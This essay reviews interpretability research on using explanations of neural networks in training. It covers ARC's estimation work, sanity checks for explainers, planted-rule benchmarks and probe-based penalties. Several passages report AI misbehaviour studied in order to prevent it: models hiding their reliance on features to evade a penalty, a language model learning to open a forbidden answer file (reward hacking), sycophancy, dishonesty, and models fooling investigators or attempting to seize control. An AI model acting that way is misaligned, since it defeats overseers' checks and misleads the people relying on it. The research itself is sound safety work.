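A proof does not assume independence, so no later discovery can overturn it. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used explanations of small transformers to prove lower bounds on their accuracy. They trained 151 one-layer models, each from a different random start, to read four numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. The models give any number about 3.4 times as much attention as they give a number one smaller, then copy what they attend to.

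The researchers wrote 102 proof strategies that use this explanation to different degrees. The figures below are averages over the 151 models, with the number of arithmetic operations as a proxy for proof length.

| Proof | Operations | Proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Use part of the explanation | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Use all of it | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Use all of it, with cruder bounds on sums | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

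The second proof uses the fact that a model gets a sequence right if it gets certain simpler sequences right, each containing at most three different numbers. Checking only those takes about four million times fewer operations. The shortest proofs also treat the attention pattern as depending only on the size of each number, which is only nearly true. Among proofs of the same length, the bound tended to be tighter for models that fitted this simplification better. This supports the idea that a better explanation gives a shorter proof or a tighter bound. However, Gross and colleagues call some of their evidence only suggestive, and the proofs gave them no qualitatively new insight into the models.

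The main obstacle was small errors that add up. Suppose an explanation ignores 100 small effects, each of which changes a score by at most 0.01. If their directions are unrelated, they'll typically change the total by about 0.1. A proof has to allow for all of them pointing the same way, for a total change of 1.0. In the real models, this allowance grew to many times the actual error and made some bounds worthless. Gross and colleagues suspect there is often no short, readable reason why such errors cancel, and ARC considers proofs unworkable for large networks. ARC's heuristic explanation of the same model estimates the errors rather than bounding them, and comes much closer to the true accuracy.

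As a training objective, though, a proven bound has an advantage over an estimate, because a network can raise the bound only by becoming more accurate or easier to prove things about. An estimate that assumes independence can be wrong in a way that training exploits. Suppose a network does something harmful when two internal signals are both on, and each is on for one input in 1,000. The default estimate is one harmful act in a million inputs, but if the signals always come on together, the true rate is one in 1,000. Training that pushed the estimate down would favour networks with such hidden connections if those connections also helped with the task. Model C got around the pneumonia penalty in this way, and an estimator can prevent it only if the explanation includes the connection.

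### Estimates that compete with sampling

ARC's *Competing with sampling* describes the group's shift in 2025 towards a more concrete research goal, which is to predict a network's outputs better than random sampling does. *Low probability estimation*, a talk on this work, presents the "matching sampling principle", the conjecture that for anything random sampling can estimate, a "mechanistic" method can do at least as well.

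An ARC researcher admits that "mechanistic" has no clear definition. Roughly, a mechanistic method must never assume that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour. If it checks 100 inputs out of a billion and all are harmless, it may correct its estimate for those 100, but it must estimate the rest from the weights. Passing the method's tests would therefore not be enough to make a model look safe if it behaves well only when its inputs look like training.

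For example, suppose a neuron outputs z when z is positive and 0 otherwise, and z follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. We can calculate its average output, 1/√(2π) or about 0.399, without running it. Estimating it by sampling would take about 21,000 runs to bring the typical error down to 0.004. Later layers are harder because their inputs are only approximately normal. ARC's algorithm, cumulant propagation, carries an approximate description of the values from layer to layer, including the most important departures from a normal distribution.

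ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) reports that this beats sampling on networks with random weights. If n is the number of neurons in each layer and ε is the typical error, the running times grow as

sampling: n² / ε²

ARC's algorithm: n / ε²

provided that the required precision rises with the width. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the algorithm sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. It did even better on rare events. With the computation for a million sampled runs, sampling is almost useless for an event that happens once in 100 million inputs. With a similar amount, ARC's algorithm sometimes estimated probabilities that small to within 30%.

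This matters for alignment because a developer could train a model against a dangerous event that had never occurred in testing. ARC tried a simple version of training on an estimate, in which one network learned to imitate another. This training worked, but no better than ordinary training.

The algorithm also becomes less competitive as networks get deeper, and it often takes longer than sampling in practice because nobody has optimised it for the hardware. More seriously, the networks had random weights. They had no learned behaviour to explain, so the presumption of independence worked well with only minor corrections. In a trained network, specific connections between neurons can matter a lot, and ARC expects the algorithm to need "advice" about which ones to track. The results therefore show that ARC can do the estimation when there is little to explain, but not whether it can find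 the explanations. ARC has since launched a public contest to improve the algorithms, also on random networks.

### Christiano's plan

In August 2026, Christiano described in *Returning to ARC* how ARC hopes to use such estimates to produce aligned models. ARC would use explanations of a network's behaviour in training to predict its behaviour elsewhere, and would build those predictions into the loss. Unlike an ordinary loss, it would depend on what the network would do in situations that developers can't set up.

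People might be unable to read the explanations. Christiano expects that an explanation of a chess program would let an estimator predict how often the program wins from a given position, using less computation than playing the games. Nobody could learn the rules of chess from the explanation or read in it that the program had stopped trying, but the estimated chance of winning would fall when that happened. Similarly, a developer could ask for the probability that an investigation of some incident would find something horribly wrong, and that probability should rise sharply if the model began an attempt to seize control. Christiano acknowledges that this fails if the model could fool the investigators too. ARC would then need a loss that refers to the causes of what people observe rather than to the observations, and he has only a partial account of how to write one.

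This standard is very different from simulatability because the reader is an algorithm. It avoids the problems with using stand-ins for human readers, but developers would have to trust the estimator without being able to follow the explanation it uses.

Christiano says the plan depends mainly on two bets. He thinks it "very likely to be true" that all computational phenomena have good explanations, and he puts the chance that finding them for neural networks is tractable at less than 50-50. He gives ARC's most ambitious goals a 10% chance of success. Success would also require the methods to work for models trained on real-world data, and ARC to finish before superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. He has recently spent little time on how to turn explanations into a loss, because he thinks finding explanations at all will probably be the bottleneck.

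### Must every regularity have an explanation?

*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) calls a version of the first bet the no-coincidence principle. The principle is that every mathematical expression has a heuristic argument that adequately explains it.

The main evidence that such explanations exist comes from mathematics. Under the presumption of independence, we would expect a³ + b³ = c³ to have about three positive whole-number solutions with a and b up to a million, but it has none. The probability of this happening by chance is about 5%, but there is a reason for it. Every large solution would have to come from a smaller one by a fixed formula, and there are no small solutions. Christiano and colleagues also sampled from a list of unsolved problems in number theory and estimated that they could find a convincing heuristic argument for more than 75%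 of the conjectures, though they relied on their own judgement of what is convincing.

Their best candidate for a counterexample is the claim that the standard axioms of set theory never lead to a contradiction. If each of the infinitely many possible proofs had its own small chance of reaching a contradiction, one of them almost certainly would. Mathematicians have some reasons to expect that none does, but it is unclear whether those reasons amount to a heuristic explanation. This case is very different from anything a network learns, so it does little to weaken ARC's plan.

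Memorised facts are a more relevant difficulty. If a network has memorised 1,000 random telephone numbers, nothing explains why they are those numbers rather than others. ARC accepts a lookup table as a good enough explanation when no other explanation has a lower total surprise. This makes the bet much safer, but a good enough explanation can then be nearly as large as the information in the network.

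The bet is also hard to test. If nobody can explain some behaviour, a supporter can say that an explanation exists but hasn't been found yet. A formal estimator would make the claim more precise, but only if the estimator were reasonable. Christiano and colleagues point out that an estimator whose estimate always followed the longest argument would trivially satisfy a version of the principle.

### Can finding an explanation cost little more than training?

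Christiano's argument for the riskier bet is that mathematicians have found thousands of surprising patterns by hand and reliably explained them by hand too. Gradient descent now finds much more complicated behaviours, so it might also be able to find explanations for them, using a similar amount of compute.

The history doesn't clearly support this, because it shows that explanations are usually found but is weaker evidence about how much work they take. In 1853 Chebyshev noticed that primes that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4 tend to outnumber those that leave a remainder of 1. Christiano and colleagues believe that many decades passed before anyone recognised the heuristic argument for this pattern. A method that has to find explanations during training would not work with such a delay. However, they expect that a thorough investigation would explain most currently unexplained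 patterns within months or perhaps years.

Cryptography gives a stronger reason for doubt. Most cryptographers believe it is possible to scramble any program so that no efficient method could learn anything from the code beyond what the program outputs. A scrambled network might have a short explanation, the original program, but nobody could find it by studying the weights. Ordinary training doesn't scramble networks on purpose, but ARC wants a method that works even against a model that conceals its reasoning. It proposes watching the network throughout training and recording each piece of structure as it appears. This is sensible because it gives the explainer information that the finished weights may hide, but it requires a method that can recognise new structure at every step.

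The ARC researcher writes that ARC has no non-trivial example of this kind that it fully understands, and that continued failure on simple examples would be "a huge red flag". Christiano says ARC can't yet explain even the simplest trained networks to its own standard, and that explaining AlgZoo, its collection of tiny models trained on algorithmic tasks, would be a major milestone. ARC is prepared to abandon any method whose compute needs grow faster than those of training. Christiano thinks that if the plan is going to fail, there is a significant chance ARC will find out within six to twelve months.

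## How well researchers can tell good explanations from bad ones

Simulatability, interchange accuracy and total surprise are proposed ways to score explanations. Before training a model on one of them, a developer needs to know whether it is valid, meaning that its scores track the quality it is supposed to measure. Repeating the measurement can't establish this. A bathroom scale that reads two kilograms too heavy will do so every morning. Its owner could catch the error by checking that the scale reads zero when empty, comparing it with another scale, or putting a known weight on it.

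Researchers can test an explainer by applying it to a network that has learned nothing, comparing it with other explainers, or using it on a network whose rule they already know. They can also test whether its explanations help people perform a task.

### How often researchers check

*From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 312 papers from 2014 to 2020 that introduced an explanation method at a leading computer science conference. A third of the papers supported their method only with examples that looked convincing, while 58% evaluated it quantitatively and 22% ran a study with users. Fewer than a quarter of those user studies, or about 5% of all the papers, involved experts in the field the method was meant for.

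Examples are weak evidence, partly because researchers can pick the best ones. Another reason is that an odd-looking explanation can come from a bad explainer or a good explainer applied to a bad model, such as model A.

Many evaluations don't directly test whether an explanation matches what the network does. Among 361 papers that introduce, apply or evaluate an explanation method, Nauta and colleagues list about 60 that compare explanations with what experts already believe, which tests plausibility. They list 18 that use artificial data with a known rule, and only five that check whether randomising the network's parameters changes the explanation. Even artificial data gives an indirect test, because a network can learn a different rule from the one that generated the data and still predict well.

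Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched a much larger set of 18,254 papers. They read the 253 whose title or abstract mentioned a test with people and counted 128 that had run one, or 0.7% of the total. The true share must be higher, because they searched for phrases such as "user evaluation" and "human experiment" but not "user study". Nauta and colleagues got 22% by reading whole papers, although they looked only at leading conferences.

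Of the 237 on-topic papers that Suh and colleagues read, 109 did not test their method on people. In some of these, the researchers argued that their method was explainable by design and needed no test. Of the 128 that did, 13 didn't report how many people took part, and some relied on two or three experts. In many, the researchers asked only whether an explanation seemed explainable, or compared it with an obviously worse one that contained grammatical errors or faulty logic.

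Better user studies would help, but they can't establish faithfulness on their own. Nauta and colleagues report the objection that people favour simple explanations that match their expectations, so users can give accurate explanations of the network low ratings. They also cite Doshi-Velez and Kim's advice that automatic measures are most suitable once user studies have shown that people understand that type of explanation. Nauta and colleagues consider building automatic measures into training the most promising research opportunity, yet about four in five papers in the field had no user study.

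### Explaining networks that have learned nothing

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues proposed a test in which a researcher explains a trained network, replaces its parameters with random values, and explains it again. If the explanation stays the same, it can't depend on anything the network learned. Adebayo and colleagues also showed that saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that matter to an image classifier, can look very much like the output of an edge detector. An edge detector would trace the outline of a bird without having learned anything about birds, so a saliency map that traces the same outline can look convincing without showing that the network recognises birds.

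Nauta and colleagues call passing this test necessary but not sufficient. For example, an explainer might read the weights of a pneumonia model correctly but swap their labels, reporting model A as 40% severity and 60% asthma. It would pass the test because its explanations change whenever the weights do, even though those explanations are wrong.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied a similar test to the features of sparse autoencoders. They trained autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on several randomised versions of each. A second language model then described 100 features per autoencoder and used the descriptions to predict which words had activated them.

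In many settings, the descriptions worked about as well for random networks as for trained ones. They worked no better than chance on a control that gave every word new random values each time it appeared. The gap between trained and random networks was clearer in the smallest models and narrower in the larger ones.

The descriptions of the random networks could still be correct. Words enter a random network as distinct patterns, and many of those patterns stay distinct after being multiplied by random numbers. A network that has learned nothing can therefore have a feature that responds only to the word "Tuesday", and "responds to Tuesday" describes that feature correctly. The score is a reasonable measure of whether a description fits a feature, but not of whether the network learned that feature.

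Heap and colleagues did find a difference when they measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over words. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, while in the random models they stayed tied to one or a few. Heap and colleagues don't claim that sparse autoencoders find nothing more in trained networks, and they cite earlier work on chess-playing transformers in which autoencoders did considerably better on trained networks than on random ones.

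### Random features in a trained network

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the network and randomised the autoencoder instead. They began with artificial data in which they knew every feature. Each data point consisted of 100 numbers and was the sum of about 20 features out of 3,200. They trained four kinds of autoencoder to reconstruct the data, then counted how many of the true features each found.

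When all features were equally common, three of the four kinds explained about 67% of the variation in the data but found almost none of the 3,200 features. BatchTopK, for example, found three. The fourth kind, TopK, found 99.9%, so the task was solvable. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real networks, all four explained about 71% of the variation. TopK found 43% of the features and the others found 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common. A developer who looked only at the reconstruction scores would have had no reason to prefer TopK.

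Nobody has a list of the true features of a real network, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary autoencoders with handicapped ones. For each feature, an autoencoder normally learns a direction in the network's internal values. One handicapped version kept these directions fixed at random. Another could change them, but each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting point (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular).

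The version with limited movement did nearly as well as an ordinary autoencoder on Gemma-2-2B, a small Google language model, explaining 79% of the variation against 85%. A language model using descriptions of its features could tell when they were active with 88% accuracy, against 90% for the ordinary autoencoder. The limited version also did as well on a causal test called RAVEL, which swaps feature values so that the model, for example, places Paris in Japan but still says that people in Paris speak French.

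Korznikov and colleagues conclude that current tests can't show that an autoencoder has found meaningful features. I think this is right, but their comparison is weaker evidence against autoencoders than it looks. Requiring a similarity of at least 0.8 to the starting direction still lets a direction turn by up to 37 degrees. Because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, it can meet this limit and have a similarity of 0.6 to a perpendicular direction that the network uses. An autoencoder trained under this limit could therefore still learn a good deal.

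The autoencoders with completely fixed directions are a stricter comparison, and they did worse on two of the tests. They explained 58% of the variation and scored 0.57 to 0.62 on RAVEL, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 for ordinary ones. But they matched ordinary autoencoders, at 0.70, on a test of how well a single feature identifies a concept, such as the sentiment of a review. Among over 70,000 random directions, one will often line up with the concept by chance. Reconstruction and causal editing scores therefore seem to give some information about learning that the single-feature test doesn't.

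### When explainers disagree

Explainers often give different answers about the same network, and when they do, at least one of them might be wrong. For example, the attribution methods that Ferreira and colleagues used ranked the words in film reviews very differently for the same classifiers. *Position* notes that even a single method can give inconsistent results, since sparse autoencoders can learn different features when they start from different random values.

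Two methods can explain the same answer differently and both be right. One may identify the words that would change the answer if someone deleted them, while the other may identify the words where a small change would affect the answer most. Work on causal abstraction also found that a network can have several valid explanations, so two circuits that look different aren't necessarily in conflict.

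Agreement between explainers is also weak evidence, because they can share a flaw. Explainers based on input gradients would all wrongly show that model D ignores asthma. Agreement is stronger evidence when the methods have different weaknesses, as LIME and MAPLE did in the tests by Plumb and colleagues. Nauta and colleagues list only ten papers that measure agreement between methods, and they class such agreement as a test of whether an explanation fits existing knowledge, not whether it is correct.

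### Planting a known rule

Researchers can test an interpretability tool on a network that contains a rule they put there, much as they would test a scale with a known weight. InterpBench, described earlier, does this for circuits in small transformers, and *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) does it for decision rules in a language model. Many such tests overlook the possibility that an investigator may be able to learn the rule by asking the model, so a tool can appear to work when the model's answers revealed the rule. *Pando* also addresses this problem.

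Each of their models makes a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to buy a car, from ten named fields. A random decision tree that uses one to four of the fields determines the right answer. The researchers fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B on 100,000 examples of each tree and kept the models that were at least 95% accurate. They trained some models to give only their decisions, some to add the true reasons, and some to add confident reasons based on fields the tree didn't use. There were 20 models for each combination of three topics, four tree sizes and these three kinds of training, or 720 in total.

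A language model acting as an investigator sees ten decisions by the model being studied and the output of one tool. It writes down the rule it thinks the model follows, and another language model applies that rule to 90 new cases. The figures below are the percentage of cases in which the result matches the studied model's real decision.

| Extra information | No stated reasons | True reasons | False reasons |
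|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's stated reasons | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

Asking the model for its reasons worked at least as well as any tool when it gave its true reasons, but slightly worse than having no extra information when it gave false ones. Gradients and relevance patching, a related method, helped by about three to six points in all three conditions. The other tools made little difference, including the logit lens, which reads a layer's values as if they were about to become the next word, and circuit tracing, which maps how features in one layer influence later ones. The margins of error are about two points either way.

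Zhong and colleagues then found that whether a field belonged to the rule accounted for 56% of the variation in relevance patching's scores and about 2% of the variation in the logit lens's. The logit lens's scores depended mostly on which field was being scored, whether or not the field mattered. This result explains the failures better than the accuracy figures do, because it doesn't depend on how skilfully the investigator used the tool.

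They also prove a limit on how much any tool can add:

best accuracy with the tool − best accuracy without it ≤ √(I / 2)

I is the amount of information about a new decision that the tool's output adds to the examples, the stated reasons and the new case, measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). The tool can't help an ideal investigator if I is zero, and it can add at most ten points if I is 0.02.

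A tool that adds no information can still help a real investigator by pointing out something the investigator had missed, and this seems possible here. A simple program that knew the rule was a decision tree took a vote among trees that fitted the ten examples, without looking inside the model. It scored 77.1%, 76.3% and 78.5% in the three conditions, about as good as the investigator with gradients. Relevance patching did better at identifying the right fields, but for trees with four fields every approach was right only 57% to 61% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing.

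To see how much the investigator could improve by using the tools better, the researchers had an AI agent try 78 variants of it over about 25 hours. The best variant beat relevance patching by one or two points, and the gain carried over to topics the agent hadn't worked on. That variant found no new source of information about the rules.

### How the rule got into the model

A planted rule is a good test only if finding it resembles finding a rule that a network learned naturally. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that their planted rules are simpler than natural ones, since real behaviour may depend on features that nobody has named. They argue that a tool's failures are still informative, because a tool that can't find a short rule about labelled fields is unlikely to succeed on something harder.

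*The Model Organism Lottery* shows how much the method of planting a quirk in a model matters. Each of its 61 models has one of three harmless quirks: believing false facts about baking cakes, favouring Italian food, or bringing up submarines in military discussions. The researchers used seven methods to plant each quirk in two small language models, OLMo2-1B and gemma-3-1b-it. They adjusted training until nearly all versions of a quirk showed it about equally often, so that differences in strength wouldn't make it easier to find in some versions than in others.

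They then tried to uncover the quirks with several techniques. One was the activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's internal values. An investigator using oracles found the right quirk 41.1% of the time on average, but only 10.8% of the time when the quirk was planted in the most realistic way, as part of the model's original training on preferred and rejected answers rather than afterwards.

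The researchers also trained 96 models to imitate the outputs of models that had a quirk. For imitators of the 61 trained models, the oracles' success rate fell to 16.3%. Changing the order of the training data made little difference, so chance variation in training probably doesn't explain these gaps. But even for a single quirk, no way of planting it was consistently the easiest to detect, because the ranking also changed with the technique. Sparse autoencoders gave so little usable signal that the researchers left them out of the main results.

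A high score on one set of planted rules is therefore poor evidence that a method works on natural ones. In this study, the usual ways of planting rules often made them easier to detect, which supports the argument that failures on planted rules matter more than successes. But failures aren't conclusive either, because planting can also put a method at a disadvantage. *Pando* used published sparse autoencoders that Google had trained on Gemma before fine-tuning added the rules, so they may have no features for those rules even if they have good ones for what Gemma learned in its original training. Both studies also used models with only one or two billion parameters.

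### Judging explanations by what people can do with them

Some researchers would judge explanations by their results and avoid the question of which one is true. *Position* treats the ability to predict how training will turn out, and to intervene when it goes wrong, as a sign of understanding. It points out that most circuit studies cover a single model, often at a single moment in training, so nobody knows whether the findings predict anything about other models. It also warns that prediction isn't enough, since someone can fit a curve to past results without understanding what produced them.

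Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, propose asking whether an explanation leads someone to a useful decision they wouldn't otherwise have made. For example, a developer might use it to fix a fault in a model, or a doctor to decide when to overrule one. They want researchers to compare the results with those of simpler approaches, such as rewriting the prompt or fine-tuning, as well as those of other interpretability methods. This is a demanding standard, because in AxBench, a benchmark they cite, prompting and fine-tuning often controlled language models better than interpretability methods did.

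Orgad and colleagues accept the usual objection that demanding usefulness now would cut off good ideas from basic research, whose benefits nobody can foresee, and they don't ask every study to be useful immediately. A more serious problem for validating a measure is that an action can succeed even when the explanation behind it is wrong. On RAVEL, which tests interventions, autoencoders whose directions stayed close to random did as well as ordinary ones. Training also selects which features to swap in that test, so some of the success may come from the selection rather than the features. Orgad and colleagues partly address this problem by asking whether an intervention works better than one on some other component and leaves unrelated behaviour unchanged. Comparing it with random features, as Korznikov and colleagues did, would make the test stricter.

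Such results are still valuable as a held-out check, because a fixed fault or a better medical decision is evidence from outside the explanation measure. They are too slow and expensive to collect at every training step, so a developer would have to train on a faster, cheaper measure and check afterwards whether it had stayed valid.

Planted rules could make that easier to find out. A developer could plant a decision tree in a model, train the model to score well on an explanation measure, and check whether the explanations still name the right fields. Zhong and colleagues have released their models and code, so the developer wouldn't have to build a benchmark from scratch. But neither they nor *The Model Organism Lottery* trained any model on an explanation score, so their results apply only to models that weren't rewarded in training for misleading the explainer.

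## Must the science of explanation come first?

Researchers still have trouble telling good explanations from bad ones, even in models that nobody rewarded for their explanations. Training on explanations may therefore seem premature. The case for waiting, which we can call the bottleneck argument, has four premises:

1. An explanation-based regulariser is only as good as its explanation measure is under optimisation.
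2. To trust a measure under optimisation, a developer needs an independent standard to check it against.
3. Only explainability research can supply that standard.
4. It has not supplied one yet.

If all four premises are true, developers can't yet trust any explanation-based regulariser. ARC plans to work in the order this suggests, finding explanations first and then building a loss from them. A developer who wants to use such a regulariser now has to reject a premise or argue that training on explanations is itself a way to improve the science.

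### When the measure only has to tip the balance

In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, Nanda argues that a measure can often be much weaker than the first premise suggests, because gradient descent generally takes the easiest route to a low loss. The measure has to be very robust if the model can do well only by defeating it. But if the model can also do well in the way the developer wants, defeating the measure only has to be harder than doing what the developer wants.

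In the pneumonia example, model B, which almost ignores asthma, and model C, which hides its reliance on it, have the same penalty, so training favors the one with the lower task loss. C's was lower by 0.05, but that assumed that hiding the reliance didn't increase it. If hiding raised C's task loss by more than 0.05, B would beat C at every λ. If asthma didn't help to predict deaths at all, B and C would have the same task loss before any increase from hiding, so even a tiny increase would be enough for B to beat C.

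Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, tested a case close to this last one. The researchers, from the interpretability company Goodfire, trained an image network to tell waterbirds from landbirds using 2,066 pictures. Every waterbird was in front of water and every landbird was in front of land, so the network could get every label right from either the bird or the background. To find out how the network represents backgrounds, they showed it 64 other birds, each on both backgrounds, and took the average difference in its internal values. This gave a direction v. Their simplest penalty is

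average of (slope of the class score along v)²

which applies the idea of Ross and colleagues to a concept inside the network instead of an input feature.

The test images included birds on the wrong background. With ordinary training, accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background was 51.6%. With penalties of this kind on the last layer, that accuracy was between 93% and 97.7%.

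In another experiment, Fel and colleagues trained a language model, Qwen3.5-9B, to combine given numbers to reach a target. The prompt gave a range containing the target, and a file that the model was told not to open gave the target itself. The target was always the lowest number in the range, so the model could also earn full reward honestly. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the share of attempts that opened the file rose from about 15% to 100% within ten updates. When the researchers subtracted from the reward a score for forbidden actions, read from the model's internal values, the model almost stopped opening the file and solved 96% to 98% of the problems honestly. The effect carried over to chess puzzles that came with a forbidden solution file. Models from ordinary training opened that file 99% of the time, compared with at most 0.4% for models trained with the internal score.

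Concept ablation fine-tuning, a method from 2025, does without a penalty. The developer finds the direction v of an unwanted concept and removes it from the internal values during fine-tuning. If v has length 1 and z stands for the internal values, the rest of the network receives

z − (z · v)v

The model then has to learn the task without that direction. Nanda, who worked on the method, says only that it "seems to somewhat work".

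In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) group it with other methods that account for an unwanted concept during training, so that there is less pressure on the model to learn that concept. They tested some of these other methods on Llama-3.1-8B, altering the training data for 5% of the prompts to teach the model an unwanted trait, such as overconfidence or excessive cheerfulness. Three methods substantially reduced most of the traits: shifting the model's activations towards the trait during training, subtracting a score for the trait from the reward, and adding an instruction to show the trait during training, then removing it afterwards. Removing the unwanted words from the data was less reliable for broad traits.

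These results support Nanda's argument, but in all of them the intended solution was easy for the model, because the birds, the numbers and the rest of the training data were enough for it to do its task well. The pneumonia records are different because a model trained on them predicts better if it uses asthma. A developer also can't usually measure in advance how hard hiding would be for the model.

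More training can also expose weaknesses that a short run doesn't. When Fel and colleagues used an internal score for harmfulness as the entire reward, the models gave far fewer harmful answers. In much longer runs, the answers turned into long moralising passages or repeated refusals, which also score as harmless. The first premise should therefore require a measure to withstand as much optimisation as the developer applies, rather than unlimited optimisation. Meeting that requirement is harder when the data favour bad reasons.

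### Checking what the model does

A developer could check whether the trained model behaves well on new data instead of asking whether an explanation is good. The test with birds on the wrong backgrounds was one such check. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* reports another, for honesty. The researchers trained a reasoning model, Qwen3-14B, against probes for dishonesty, then pressured it to contradict beliefs it had stated earlier. Its honesty score on 100 prompts rose from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75, depending on the type of probe, with little or no loss of general ability. For example, when a user demanded an article proving that *Tyrannosaurus rex* never existed, the original model wrote one, while the retrained model objected that the animal was real.

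Checking behaviour can also reveal problems that tests of the explanation miss. Fel and colleagues compared two ways of finding the background direction in the bird pictures. One took the average difference between water and land backgrounds, and the other trained a probe to tell them apart as accurately as possible. Accuracy on the worst group was about 90% when they penalised the averaged direction and about 80% when they penalised the probe's. A probe can use any value that helps it detect the background, even one that doesn't itself change with the background. A developer who chose the direction that best detected backgrounds could therefore have trained with the worse one.

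In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce false claims by Gemma-3-12B-IT, a Google language model. They used a stronger check, because factual claims can be verified with a web search. First, a larger model with web search labelled the claims in Gemma's answers as supported or false. The researchers then trained one probe to locate claims in Gemma's internal values and another to estimate whether each claim was false. When the second probe flagged a claim as likely false, Gemma had to keep, retract or correct it. Two more probes scored the retractions and corrections, and Gemma learned by reinforcement from those scores, multiplied by ratings for readability and relevance. During training, these last two probes read a frozen copy of the original model, so changes to Gemma's internal values couldn't affect the score directly.

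The full system made 58% fewer false claims than the original model. This figure has three parts:

| Source of the reduction | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| The trained model makes fewer false claims to begin with | 10 |
| Corrections inserted into an answer make the rest of it more accurate | 35 |
| Corrections resolve the false claims themselves | 13 |

Only the first part comes from the trained model without the probes and corrections. The original model achieved a reduction of roughly 31% with the same probes and inserted corrections but no extra training. The full system also chose the best of 32 attempts at each correction. Training helped, but "58% fewer" greatly overstates how much the model itself changed.

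The model made an average of 63.4 checkable claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before training, so it didn't achieve this by saying less. Its scores on ten standard tests changed little. The largest drop was two points on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The main weakness is that the same model, using the same procedure, supplied the labels for the probes and judged the final answers. If that model wrongly accepts a certain kind of claim, training may have encouraged such claims and the evaluation would have missed them. Prasad and colleagues audited samples by hand to reduce this risk.

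These experiments don't refute the second premise, because each result was checked against something outside the measure. But they show that the standard can concern the model's behaviour instead of its explanations. This works only if the developer can find cases where good and bad reasons lead to different outputs, and can tell which output is right. New patients from the same hospitals would not supply such cases for the asthma rule, and training can't supply them for a model that behaves well only when it believes it is being trained. The honesty test relies on the model's stated beliefs, so a model that consistently misstated its beliefs could pass.

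### Narrow measures and unnamed problems

*Features as Rewards* also counts against the claim that only explainability research can supply the standard, since the standard there was a web search. Doctors needed no theory of explanation to know that asthma should not lower a patient's risk. A developer with a narrow purpose may need only a narrow measure, which an expert or an ordinary test can often check. Prasad and colleagues used the probes because they were much cheaper than the search. Scoring the first 300 training steps with them cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 for the larger model.

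But someone has to name the problem first, and the pneumonia researchers could not name the rules that worried them most.

Fel and colleagues tried to avoid this problem with chest X-rays. They trained a classifier to detect collapsed lungs on 1,152 images in which every patient with a collapsed lung had a chest drain and no other patient did. The classifier could therefore learn to detect the drain rather than the collapsed lung. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to find 120 internal features that separated the two groups. They then asked a language model to rate how likely each feature was to be a spurious clue, without telling it which patients had drains. It picked out features for tubes, and also for heart-monitor leads and text printed on the images. The researchers then penalised the classifier for relying on directions built from these features.

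Accuracy on the worst of the four groups was 33.3% with ordinary training and 56.0% with training data in which drains and collapsed lungs were unrelated. Some versions of the penalty matched or beat 56.0%, but each group had only 25 test patients, so a single patient changes a group's accuracy by four points. The researchers also chose their settings using patients whose drains were already labelled and told the language model to look for medical equipment, both of which required them to suspect a problem in advance.

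Even so, this method is closer to what the pneumonia researchers needed than a penalty on a feature they had already named. A language model that can describe what a collapsed lung looks like might identify a clue that no doctor had considered. But the method depends on the autoencoder having a feature for that clue and on the language model describing it correctly. Both are questions for explainability research. The third premise is therefore false for problems that someone can name and test, but much more plausible for the rest.

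### Learning by training

Few people would claim that explainability research has already produced a general standard for judging explanations. Popular tests can give similar scores to trained and random features, and Nanda writes that there is no lie detector he trusts. Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* argues for training with interpretability tools and describes the company's approach as "fundamentally gated on our ability to interpret models".

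Goodfire, an interpretability company with a commercial interest in this approach, wants to use interpretability tools to see what a model would learn from each training example, then let it learn only the intended part. For example, a model trained on mathematics solutions written in pirate slang would learn both mathematics and pirate slang. An autoencoder could identify the features each solution would strengthen, and the developer could keep only the ones for mathematics.

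Goodfire accepts that better interpretability will be needed, but denies that it has to be finished first. Broad traits such as caution and wordiness are already fairly easy to detect and change, and the company expects work on these to lead to harder cases. It also argues that training gives the field a measure of progress it lacks, one tied to a result people care about. Researchers can check whether their tools make training produce the model they wanted, and a failure may reveal a gap in their understanding. The bird experiment supports this, since training on two directions revealed a difference that a detection test would not have shown.

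But training can succeed without improving anyone's understanding. Fel and colleagues studied sycophancy by measuring how often a language model gives up its answer when a user objects. Training the OLMo 3 model on pairs of better and worse responses made it do this much more often, although a language model judged fewer than 1% of the training examples sycophantic. They found a direction that separated sycophantic replies from others with an AUC of 0.98. One penalty for relying on this direction prevented nearly all of the increase and kept the improvements on six standard tests. It also worked on models with 13 and 32 billion parameters.

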